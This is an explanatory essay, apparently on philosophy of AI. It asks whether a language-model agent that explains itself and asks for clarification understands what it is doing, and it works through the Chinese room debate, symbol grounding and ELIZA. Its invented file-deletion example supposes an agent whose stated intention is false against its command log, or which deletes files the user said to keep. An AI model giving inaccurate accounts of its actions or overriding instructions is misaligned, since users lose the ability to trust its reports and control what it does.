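# When an AI system explains its intent and asks for clarification: understanding or dialogue competence?

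## What does the system do, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, so that some of its text leads to actions such as opening a file, sending a message or running a command. People interrupt an agent while it works to ask what it is doing, and they often get a good answer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good answer is a sign that the agent understands what is going on.

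In an invented example, a user tells an agent to "delete the old reports" in a folder. Partway through, the user types, "Stop. Why are you deleting those?" The agent answers that it took "old" to mean unchanged for a year and that it was freeing space. Then it asks whether it should keep signed reports.

The agent does three things here. It replies to the point the user raised when interrupting. It states an intention, a commitment to a goal or plan that guides later reasoning and action. And it makes a clarification request, a question meant to settle what another speaker meant or wants. Each of these can succeed or fail separately, although we tend to judge them together because people do all three so smoothly. If the log of commands shows that the agent picked files by the year in their names and never checked when they were last changed, the stated intention is false, even though the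 reply fits and the question is useful. The stated intention could instead be accurate and the question unnecessary, because the agent listed the folder a minute ago and no report in it is signed. Or all three might read well, but the agent deletes the signed reports after the user says to keep them.

Even within the statement of intention, some parts are easier to check than others. Anyone can check "unchanged for a year" against the command, but "freeing space" is harder to check because the user never mentioned space. That purpose has a visible source if a warning about a full disk came up earlier. Otherwise, the agent may have supplied people's usual reason for deleting old reports.

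Such exchanges are routine. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study covered millions of interactions, many of them with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask something more often than people interrupted it. Of its pauses, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason people interrupted (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These figures come from the developer and measure how often such exchanges happen, not how well the agent handles them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds that handling interruptions in long web tasks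 remains hard even for strong models.

### How an agent comes to produce these turns

The model at the core of the agent takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to lower a penalty over a very large body of text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The resulting model approximates how language tends to continue, given what came before, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that it is not a table of canned completions. In human writing, an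 explanation tends to follow "Why are you deleting those?", so an explanation is a likely continuation whatever the deletions were for.

A model fresh from pretraining might just as well continue the user's message with a second complaint. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Lin argues that this stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not, as popularly pictured, a removable filter on a neutral core. In the old reports example, the model says "I", admits how it read an ambiguous word and asks a considerate question. Human raters plausibly reward these habits, so an observer can infer little from them. But the observer can't dismiss them as separate from whatever the model has learned about files and people's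 wishes, because the same weights hold both.

The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, and the model relies on a written record. In Claude Code, this record contains the conversation, file contents, command output, standing instructions and notes inserted by the surrounding software, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When the user asks why the agent did something, the model answers by continuing this record. It has no separate record of its reasons and works from internal states that it derives from the text. When the record grows too long, Claude Code condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The agent could still explain itself fluently even if half of the original instruction were missing.

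Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, and some products show it to the user. This reasoning is more text, which is added to the record and affects the text that follows. A line such as "old probably means not modified in a year" would be better evidence for the stated intention if the agent had written it before the delete command than if it first appeared after the interruption, because it could have influenced the command only if it came first, though even then it may not have.

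*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the record, calls the model and checks the output for a tool call, such as a command to list files with their dates. If there is one, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call. Tools can make a large difference to performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, a model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

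Asking the user is one more action in this loop. Claude Code has a tool for it called AskUserQuestion. The model writes one to four questions with suggested answers, and Anthropic explains that the run halts until the person responds. If a developer restricts the agent's tools and leaves this one off the list, the agent cannot ask this way. Subagents, the helpers that an agent launches for part of a job, do not have the tool either. So an agent can fail to ask a question for reasons unrelated to what the model understands.

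The harness can also cause a question to appear. Requests for permission come through the same channel as the model's questions, and the harness holds back a command, such as one to delete a file, until the user approves it. This looks much like a question from the agent, but a rule in the settings triggers it, without the model judging that these particular files might matter. The harness can also stop a command. If the user presses the escape key, the harness cancels the running command, and the model doesn't have to interpret the keypress. If the user types a correction while commands are running, the model reads it only once they have finished, by which time more reports may be gone. In the invented exchange, the harness alone could have caused the halt, but the model produced the explanation and the question about signed reports.

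### Three things there are to understand

Dialogue competence is the ability to produce fitting turns in a conversation, including replies, questions and repairs (turns that correct a misunderstanding). The agent in the example plainly shows some of this ability.

Understanding is harder to define. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word has no agreed rigorous definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it a "protean concept". Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe in *Machine understanding* (2026) that philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how it fits together. They report a proposal by the philosopher James Woodward that explains this "seeing" less metaphorically, as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. By extension, understanding a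 situation means grasping how its goals, actions, facts and people's wishes depend on one another, so that a change in one changes what the system infers and does. An agent that understood the user's situation would handle the reports differently if it learned that the folder held the only copies, or that an auditor was due on Monday.

Intentionality is easily confused with intending to act, but it is broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) defines it as the power of minds to be about, represent or stand for things and states of affairs. The belief that a disk is full has intentionality because it is about the disk, even though it involves no plan. The entry warns against the confusion and traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, comparing the mind to a bow that can be aimed at different targets. The agent's answer raises the questions of whether the words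 "signed reports" are about anything for the agent, or only for the user who reads them, and whether the agent had the intention it stated.

The question "Does it understand?" also covers several kinds of understanding. Understanding the words means knowing such things as that "old" can refer to when somebody last changed a file. Understanding the situation means knowing which files this user would miss. Understanding oneself, in this case, means being right about what led to the choice of these files. A temporary worker on the first morning understands the phrase "old reports" but doesn't know which ones the office needs. People who understand a situation well can still be wrong about their own motives.

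In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw similar distinctions between kinds of understanding, based on the model's internals. A model has conceptual understanding when its internal features connect the different ways one thing can appear, so that "report", "quarterly summary" and a file name ending in "_rpt" all activate the same feature. State-of-the-world understanding adds factual connections between features and updates them as the facts change, for example when a report that existed a minute ago no longer does. Principled understanding arises when a model stops relying on separately memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. The scheme helps separate understanding words from understanding a situation, but none of its tiers concerns the model's understanding of its own workings.

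Acting may help an AI system understand the words it uses. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, an agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete", which a system that only reads text never gets. But this feedback arrives mostly as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers later train on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in this way changes what a model represents.

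### What does it understand, in what sense, and by what standard?

Chen and colleagues propose framing the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. Their five steps are to specify the system, specify the target, choose a notion of understanding, check that the evidence suits both that notion and the breadth of the claim, and only then make the claim.

The system S could be language models in general, one trained model, that model together with its tools and instructions, or a model and a person taken as a unit. In the old-reports case, the user noticed that something might be wrong. If the signed reports survive, the user and the agent handled the situation well together, and the agent doesn't deserve all the credit. The target also needs narrowing, because an agent might understand that deletion is hard to undo without understanding which reports the user's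 work depends on.

The framework has two core accounts of what "understand" means. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the target, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist who thinks that understanding consists in test performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who treats performance as indirect evidence of what is inside will choose EQUATION, because it represents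 how distance depends on time. The two scientists agree on the scores, so repeating the test won't settle their disagreement. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table, where LOOK-UP fails.

The agent's question about signed reports could arise in either of two ways. One system might ask it because, in the office correspondence it learned from, talk of deleting reports often came with a mention of signatures. Another might work out the question from the facts that deletion destroys a file and that a signed original is hard to replace. Both would ask it in the same words. If they were then given a folder of laboratory photographs in which only the unprocessed originals were irreplaceable, the first system would ask nothing or ask about signatures again, while the second should ask about the originals.

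Either account can add further requirements. Some philosophers require the right history, meaning that the ability or representation must come from suitable contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had treated a different but similar Alex. Anyone who says the AI understands only the Alex it has met treats history as a requirement. By that standard, an agent with long experience of this user has a better claim to understand what she wants from the folder than one that relies on what users generally want, even if both ask her the same question. The other possible requirement is subjective experience.

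Most arguments about a striking conversation go wrong because the evidence doesn't match the claim. On a model-based account, a conversation can only be indirect evidence, and on an ability-based account, one good exchange is a very small sample of the ability. Chen and colleagues add that performance on a measure becomes poor evidence once someone has optimised the system for that measure, and developers do optimise for apt explanations and polite questions. However, van Duijn and colleagues caution that a model can have the capacity and still fail a test because of the wording of the prompt or the required format of the answer. They rank evidence by depth. Behaviour is the easiest to collect, probes of a model's internal activity can show what information it encodes, and the strongest evidence comes from altering that activity to see whether behaviour changes too. They find hardly any evidence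 beyond behaviour for agents working in an environment.

By this standard, the old-reports exchange supports only the claim that this agent, with these tools, can give a plausible explanation and ask a relevant question when a user challenges a deletion. It does not show whether the explanation is true or whether the answer to the question would change anything.

### Are understanding and dialogue competence rivals?

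People often argue as if an agent had either understanding or mere skill at conversation. The definitions differ, but one of these can be part of how the other works. To produce fitting turns about any folder, for any user, after any interruption, a system would have to keep track of which files it has removed, what the user has said, and what would follow from a yes or a no. A system that does this has some understanding of the situation, and its dialogue competence partly consists in that. A system that manages only in familiar cases, on the strength of familiar phrases, deserves the word "mere". Which description fits is an empirical matter, and the same agent may earn different answers for a folder of reports and for something stranger. (Linguists' distinction between formal competence, a mastery of the patterns of language, and functional competence in using it to get things done leaves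 room for the same mixture.)

Lin thinks it is a mistake to treat fluent, first-person text as proof of a mind, or to treat next-word prediction as proof that nothing in the system has to do with meaning. Lin credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains: they generalise systematically, learn from examples in the record and reason in several steps. Lin also says that they lack human-like understanding and unified intentions, but asserts this more than argues for it. Van Duijn and colleagues take a similar middle position on language. They also mention a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The even split suggests that the researchers were not all answering the same question.

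Understanding also comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* makes it depend on how well someone can use a theory of the subject, how well the theory fits the facts and how justified the person is in relying on it, with a threshold above which one may say without qualification that the person understands. Chen and colleagues describe depth differently for model-based and ability-based understanding. In the model-based sense, a grasp of Newton's laws is deeper than a grasp of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because one can derive Kepler's from Newton's. In the ability-based sense, deeper understanding means reliable success over a wider range of cases. An agent that asks about signed reports, and would also ask about files that have no other copy or that another program needs, understands deletion better than one that knows only about signatures. One can say this without deciding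 whether either agent has crossed a threshold.

Saying that understanding comes in degrees does not answer someone who holds that an AI system has none. The philosopher John Searle claims that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs. Others connect understanding with consciousness. All the tests so far concern functional understanding, which is defined only by what a system can infer and do, and they leave open whether the system has any experience. Most people working on AI treat that as a separate question, but some philosophers doubt that understanding and experience can be separated. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but more recent ones have argued that something like conscious imagining is essential. In their example, a person who knows that the Sun is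 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may understand this more deeply after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, perhaps in a way that a being without experience could not.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience may be only a necessary cause of understanding. A person might need to have felt love to build an internal model of it, even if the understanding lies in the model rather than the feeling. This is somewhat plausible for grief or love. It is less clear what an agent would need to feel to work out which reports its user can do without, though a follower of Searle would reply that working this out as a program does is still not understanding.

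## Does the Chinese room argument show that no program could understand?

Searle uses a thought experiment called the Chinese room to argue that no program understands. If the argument works, nobody needs to examine the agent that was deleting old reports to know that it didn't understand, because a language model is a program.

### The room and its first target

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. Searle's example was SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. In one of the stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs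 could also answer no, because they had a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI concluded that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, and a third with more English rules for which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories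 in English, and from outside, both sets of answers look equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

The room could also run the file-deleting agent. A user's instruction arrives in Chinese, followed by a list of files. The man looks up the shapes, makes marks on scratch paper and passes out slips, which a machine outside runs as delete commands. Then a slip arrives that means "Stop, why are you doing that?" He looks up its shapes, checks his scratch paper and copies out a long row of characters. The user reads the agent's explanation and its question about signed reports, and replies that it should keep them. The man looks up more shapes, and none of his later slips deletes a signed report.

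The man doesn't know that anyone interrupted him, that there are any reports, or that he has just explained himself and asked a question. He intends to follow the rulebook, but that isn't the intention the user read about. The room has also done more than hold a good conversation, since the user's answer changed which files were kept. Searle lets the rulebook be as good as anyone likes, so pointing out that today's agents do better than SAM doesn't answer him. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and puts his own German well below his English, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

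### Do the premises hold?

Searle's 1984 book restates the argument without the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets it out in this form:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

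Syntax here means rules that depend only on the form of symbols, and semantics means what the symbols mean. The words "by themselves" limit the conclusion. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) distinguishes whether a machine can think from whether it could think just by running a program. He thinks machines can obviously think, because brains are machines.

The premise that programs are formal is true of a program as a text, but strong AI is about running programs, in which physical events cause other physical events. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Searle's answer is that the same program can run on water pipes, or on a computer made from toilet paper and small stones, so the program doesn't supply whatever a particular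 machine's physics adds. But this doesn't address the pattern of causes that all these machines share, including the definite way the later steps would have differed if the input had been different.

In the 1990s, Searle denied that even this pattern is a real feature of the machine. He argued that one can read a program into anything, including the molecules of a wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and others replied that a wall lacks the pattern. Its molecules might happen to match one run of a word processor, but they wouldn't have matched a different run if somebody had pressed a different key. Block seems to be right, and this matters for the old reports because understanding a situation depends partly on what a system would have done if the facts had been different.

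Few people deny that minds have contents, but Margaret Boden worries that nobody understands very well what having content means, and that an argument that depends on this idea therefore gives only weak support for its conclusion.

The remaining claim, that syntax isn't enough for semantics, gets some support from formal logic, where a logician lays down symbols and rules first and interprets them separately. But a logician's system is inert, whereas a computer's states have causes and effects, and two families of theories hold that a physical system's states get their meaning from causes. On internalist theories, a state means "kiwi" because of its connections to the system's other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". On externalist theories, it means "kiwi" because of a suitable causal connection to actual kiwis. Either way, a computer could have meaningful states without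 anyone, including the computer, being aware that they were meaningful. Searle accepts neither kind of theory. He supports the claim with the room itself, so his argument is only as strong as the inference from the man's not understanding Chinese to the conclusion that no program could produce understanding.

### Is the man the right place to look?

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored characters does. The man is only one part of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which characters refer to hamburgers. Searle also objects that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether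 right answers are enough. By that standard, he says, his stomach would understand too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

The stomach is a weak comparison, because digestion doesn't vary with what somebody asked or which files exist. The memorising answer is better, but the man may contain the system without knowing whatever it knows. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them if asked. David Cole, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, adds that the Chinese answers aren't the man's. If someone asks him in English what he is doing, he will say that he is copying out characters, but the same question in Chinese gets an answer about old reports. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to a "virtual mind",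 as distinct from the man as a video game character is from the console.

Roger Penrose finds the idea of such a mind very implausible. Different answers don't prove that there are two minds in the room, but Cole's argument doesn't require them to. Searle inferred that nothing in the room understands Chinese from the fact that the man doesn't. If any understanding would belong to a different mind, the man's ignorance is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

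### Would contact with the world help?

A person who knows what a hamburger is has usually seen or eaten one, but the room has no such contact with the things its symbols refer to. The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle first observes that this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. Jerry Fodor replied that a man following a rulebook may be the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things, but that this doesn't show every link would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

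Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks a language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way would only ever get from characters to more characters. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses and building the rest from those.

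Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, but never sees the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can respond acceptably with the sort of praise it has seen before. But when an angry bear appears and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they took to be a relation between words and something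 outside language, such as what a speaker intends.

The bear example is now the less convincing part of the story. A language model is trained on far more than two people's chatter, including a good deal about bears, and can offer sensible advice. That counts against the prediction that the octopus must fail, but not against the claim about meaning, which concerned what the octopus's words are connected to rather than whether its advice is good.

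Images seem to supply the missing connection to the world. Some models accept pictures as well as text, and Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* points out that a user can aim a phone at an apple, ask what it is and get the right answer. Searle could reply that the picture reaches the model only as numbers. But an apple reaches a human brain only as nerve signals, so if such encoding ruled out contact with the world, people wouldn't have any either.

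Tools give the file-deleting agent a similar connection, because its commands act on particular files and it gets the results back. People also reach files through software, so their contact with a file isn't much closer. The agent's connection to the rest of the user's situation is weaker. A signed report might be worth keeping because a client will ask for it next spring, and the agent has only text about the client. So its word for a file may be well grounded while its words for what the user would regret losing are poorly grounded, even in the same sentence. By 2012, Harnad was arguing that better connections still wouldn't be enough, because even a robot whose symbols were grounded in the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

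### What if the program copied a brain?

SAM did not work like a brain, so some critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's head as she reads a story and answers questions. They argued that if she understands the story, the simulation must too. In reply, Searle has the man in the room operate water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man follows instructions for turning valves on and off, each connection stands for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the order of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

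Paul and Patricia Churchland answered the argument in 1990 with a thought experiment called the luminous room. A sceptic tests Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet in a dark room. This should produce such waves, but the sceptic sees no light and declares the theory false. The sceptic is wrong because a hand moves far too slowly to make waves that we can see. Steven Pinker endorses the comparison and thinks the Chinese room slows a computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

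The luminous room shows that our failure to notice any understanding in a room is weak evidence that there is none. It can't show that computation is understanding, though, because physicists had independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and there is no comparably established theory of what understanding consists in. Searle would also reject the comparison because moving magnets have physical effects, whereas in his view formal symbols have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program when it runs. This objection raises again the earlier question of whether a running program is merely formal.

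Another thought experiment is harder for Searle to answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with a device that fires exactly as the old neuron did, and Searle, in his room, operates the devices by following a program. Otto's behaviour never changes. If he has stopped understanding by the end, when did he stop, and could he have noticed? Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, Otto would go on talking just as before while gradually ceasing to mean anything by it. Searle can accept this, but his intuition about the water pipes is weak support for such an odd conclusion.

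Whether the rainstorm comparison applies depends on what kind of thing understanding is. An artificial heart is not a biological heart, but it pumps real blood. Chalmers holds that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. A simulated rainstorm doesn't meet this condition, because rain has to be wet. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding meets it, so the comparison with rain can't settle their dispute.

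### How do we know that anyone understands?

We judge whether other people understand by how they behave. According to the other-minds reply, we should judge that a computer understands if it behaves equally well. In 1950, Alan Turing had similarly suggested counting a machine as intelligent if it could pass for a human in typed conversation. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that it can't be just computation and output, since the room has those without understanding.

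This assumes that the Chinese room argument has already succeeded, and it doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases. Searle allows that Martians might understand with brains made of different material. He says we credit dogs and apes with minds because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of material like ours. With Martians, we would have only their behaviour to tell us whether they understood.

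Critics have also objected that natural selection can favour creatures only for how they behave. If a creature that understands behaves exactly like one that merely processes information, selection can't favour it, and it's puzzling that understanding evolved at all. This objection is weaker than it looks, because understanding may just be how brains manage to behave well. Selection could have favoured such brains even if they never competed with brains that produced the same behaviour without understanding.

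Elsewhere, Searle treats behaviour as evidence of understanding, a concession that matters more for the interrupted agent. Some critics combined all the replies to his argument into one robot with a simulated brain and completely human behaviour. Searle agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to suppose that this robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should drop the idea once we learned that a formal program explained the robot's behaviour.

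### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality, the property of being about something, can be original or derived. A shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality because it needs no interpreter. The intentionality of a shopping list is derived, since the list is about milk only because people interpret it that way. Searle holds that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. In his view, when the agent asks about "signed reports", the phrase means something to the user but nothing to the agent.

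One objection is that a reader can misinterpret a sentence. Suppose a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room", and a listener thinks it refers to a different robot. The listener is mistaken, so the listener's interpretation can't determine which robot the sentence is about. Similarly, the user might take "signed reports" to mean the ones she signed, when the agent's commands pick out files with anybody's signature. Searle could say that English speakers in general determine what the phrase means, whatever this user thinks. According to Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Borg argued similarly in 2025 that a model's output has real meaning because it belongs to an existing practice of communication, but that the model has no original intentionality. That accounts well for the agent's words, but it doesn't explain why its next commands spare exactly the signed files, and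 causal theories of meaning start from connections of that sort.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, reject the division altogether. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them predicts its behaviour well, and that all intentionality is derived, including ours. Fred Dretske thinks that genuine content needs the right history, such as natural selection or learning. He compared the states of machines that people build to counterfeit money, which can look perfect and still have the wrong origin. On the face of it, a system that acquired its states by learning could escape this criticism, although Dretske's view leaves open whether predicting text is the right kind of learning.

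Searle came to hold that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious, and in 2010 he said the room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift. Nonzero is wrong to claim that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. Searle allows there that some other chemistry might produce it, but no step of the argument uses it.

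If understanding has to be potentially conscious, then studying how a model represents files won't settle whether it understands them, and there is no agreed test for consciousness that could. The requirement also has odd results. Someone might hear "What is the sum of 5 and 7?", have the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14, and still answer "12" because the rest of their brain used the right numbers. It isn't clear that this person failed to understand the question, which suggests that "understanding" doesn't mean only the experience.

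### What if nobody wrote the rulebook?

Searle never tells us much about the rulebook. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that this is where the intelligence is. Somebody outside can ask in Chinese for the sum or product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions and the book has finitely many pages, so it can't list the answers. It must contain a method of doing arithmetic. Choi measures the difference with a quantity called intelligence density,

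I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so I is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries, and I falls to about 0.0002. A method for multiplying numbers of any size keeps the same length while its outputs increase without limit, so I does too, and Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication.

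Choi claims that this refutes the premise about syntax and semantics wherever correct answers can be specified, because in those areas meaning is just the arrangement of operations that produces correct outputs. Searle wouldn't accept that definition, since he assumed from the start that the room's outputs were correct and denied that this was enough for understanding. Choi also leaves the origin of intentionality for other work, and it is hard to specify the correct answer to a question like "Which of these would she want to keep?" But Choi is right that Searle's picture of a man matching one squiggle to another hides how much the rulebook would have to contain.

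Nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how such a model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that it learns in training. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the network then adjusts them to the sentence, so that "play" has a different vector in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Nonzero gives a toy example with two numbers, one for how deadly an animal is and one for how fast. A rattlesnake at (8, 3) is about 3.2 units from a scorpion at (5, 2) and 7.3 from a tiger at (10, 10). Real models use thousands of dimensions, and nobody assigns them such neat labels. Nonzero concludes that a model has semantics as well as syntax, and declares the Chinese room argument dead.

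Kim argues more carefully that the thought experiment is persuasive because it assumes a particular picture of how the system works. In the room, somebody else wrote the fixed rules, and the characters for "mountain" and "river" are related only in the ways the rules state. Trained networks don't fit this picture. Kim cites a small network that learned modular addition (the clock arithmetic in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which nobody had put into its data or design. Another network, trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board.

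Kim also relies on findings that models trained on pictures and models trained on text arrange concepts in similar ways. Kim argues that the simplest explanation is that both reflect the structure of the world, the only thing their training has in common. But both kinds of training data also reflect people's choices about what to photograph and what to write about. A 2026 reanalysis also found that the overall similarity shrinks considerably after correcting for network size, although the same concepts still tend to be close neighbours across models.

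Searle could update the room by giving the man a list of the network's weights and English instructions for multiplying and adding them. With a billion weights and one multiplication a second, each token would take him about thirty years. He would still know no more Chinese than before, since the instructions concern only the numbers, not what they stand for. Searle wrote that his argument applied to any computer simulation of the mind, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. So if the man's ignorance was enough to refute strong AI in 1980, it still is. Kim concedes that the formal argument may survive, and that a system can track structure without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Many critics of language models keep Searle's conclusion in another form. Kim observes that Bender and colleagues revived the same intuition in 2021 when they described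 the models as "stochastic parrots".

Nonzero's verdict is therefore too strong. Searle denied that the symbols are about anything for the model, and a learned map of meanings doesn't show that they are. But the map does weaken his case in another way. SAM's rulebook held only a modest script about restaurants, so it was easy to believe that nothing else in the room understood any more than the man did. The Churchlands and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about systems of that kind, but thought he was wrong to extend his verdict to neural networks. A trained network contains much more besides the man, and his ignorance isn't evidence about whether the rest understands.

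### What this means for the interrupted agent

If the argument works, a user who knows the agent is a program can't tell from its answer, however good, whether it understands in Searle's sense. The room could have given the same explanation, asked the same question and spared the same files. She could still learn a lot about what the agent is likely to do with her folder, because the argument doesn't apply to functional understanding. Searle would object only to calling that understanding.

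Asking the agent whether it understands wouldn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, and minutes later that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense. On Searle's view, neither answer is evidence of whether it understands. Even someone who rejects his view has reason to discount the answers, since the human writing used to train a model includes both sides of this debate.

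If the argument fails, running a program may sometimes be enough for understanding, but it doesn't follow that it was enough in this case. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt think Searle refuted the claim that any program able to pass Turing's test must understand, but not the claim that some program could meet our ordinary standards for understanding. Even if some programs do meet those standards, this agent might not. Clark thinks Searle was wrong about programs in general but right that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, and someone could take the same view of an agent that asks about signed reports.

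## Can a system converse this well without understanding?

Even if running a program can sometimes be enough for understanding, the agent that was deleting old reports might only talk well. Two programs written at MIT more than fifty years ago already gave the same kinds of reply as the agent. ELIZA asked questions, and SHRDLU could also explain what it had done. They worked so differently that the same kind of reply is strong evidence of understanding in SHRDLU but no evidence of it in ELIZA.

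### ELIZA's questions and SHRDLU's reasons

ELIZA held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist, and its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wanted readers to see how little this took. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) gives the example of a user who types, "It seems that you hate me." The program found the keyword "you" and tried a template that fitted any sentence with "me" somewhere after "you". It copied whatever stood between the two words into a stock frame and printed "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wanting to seem interested, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

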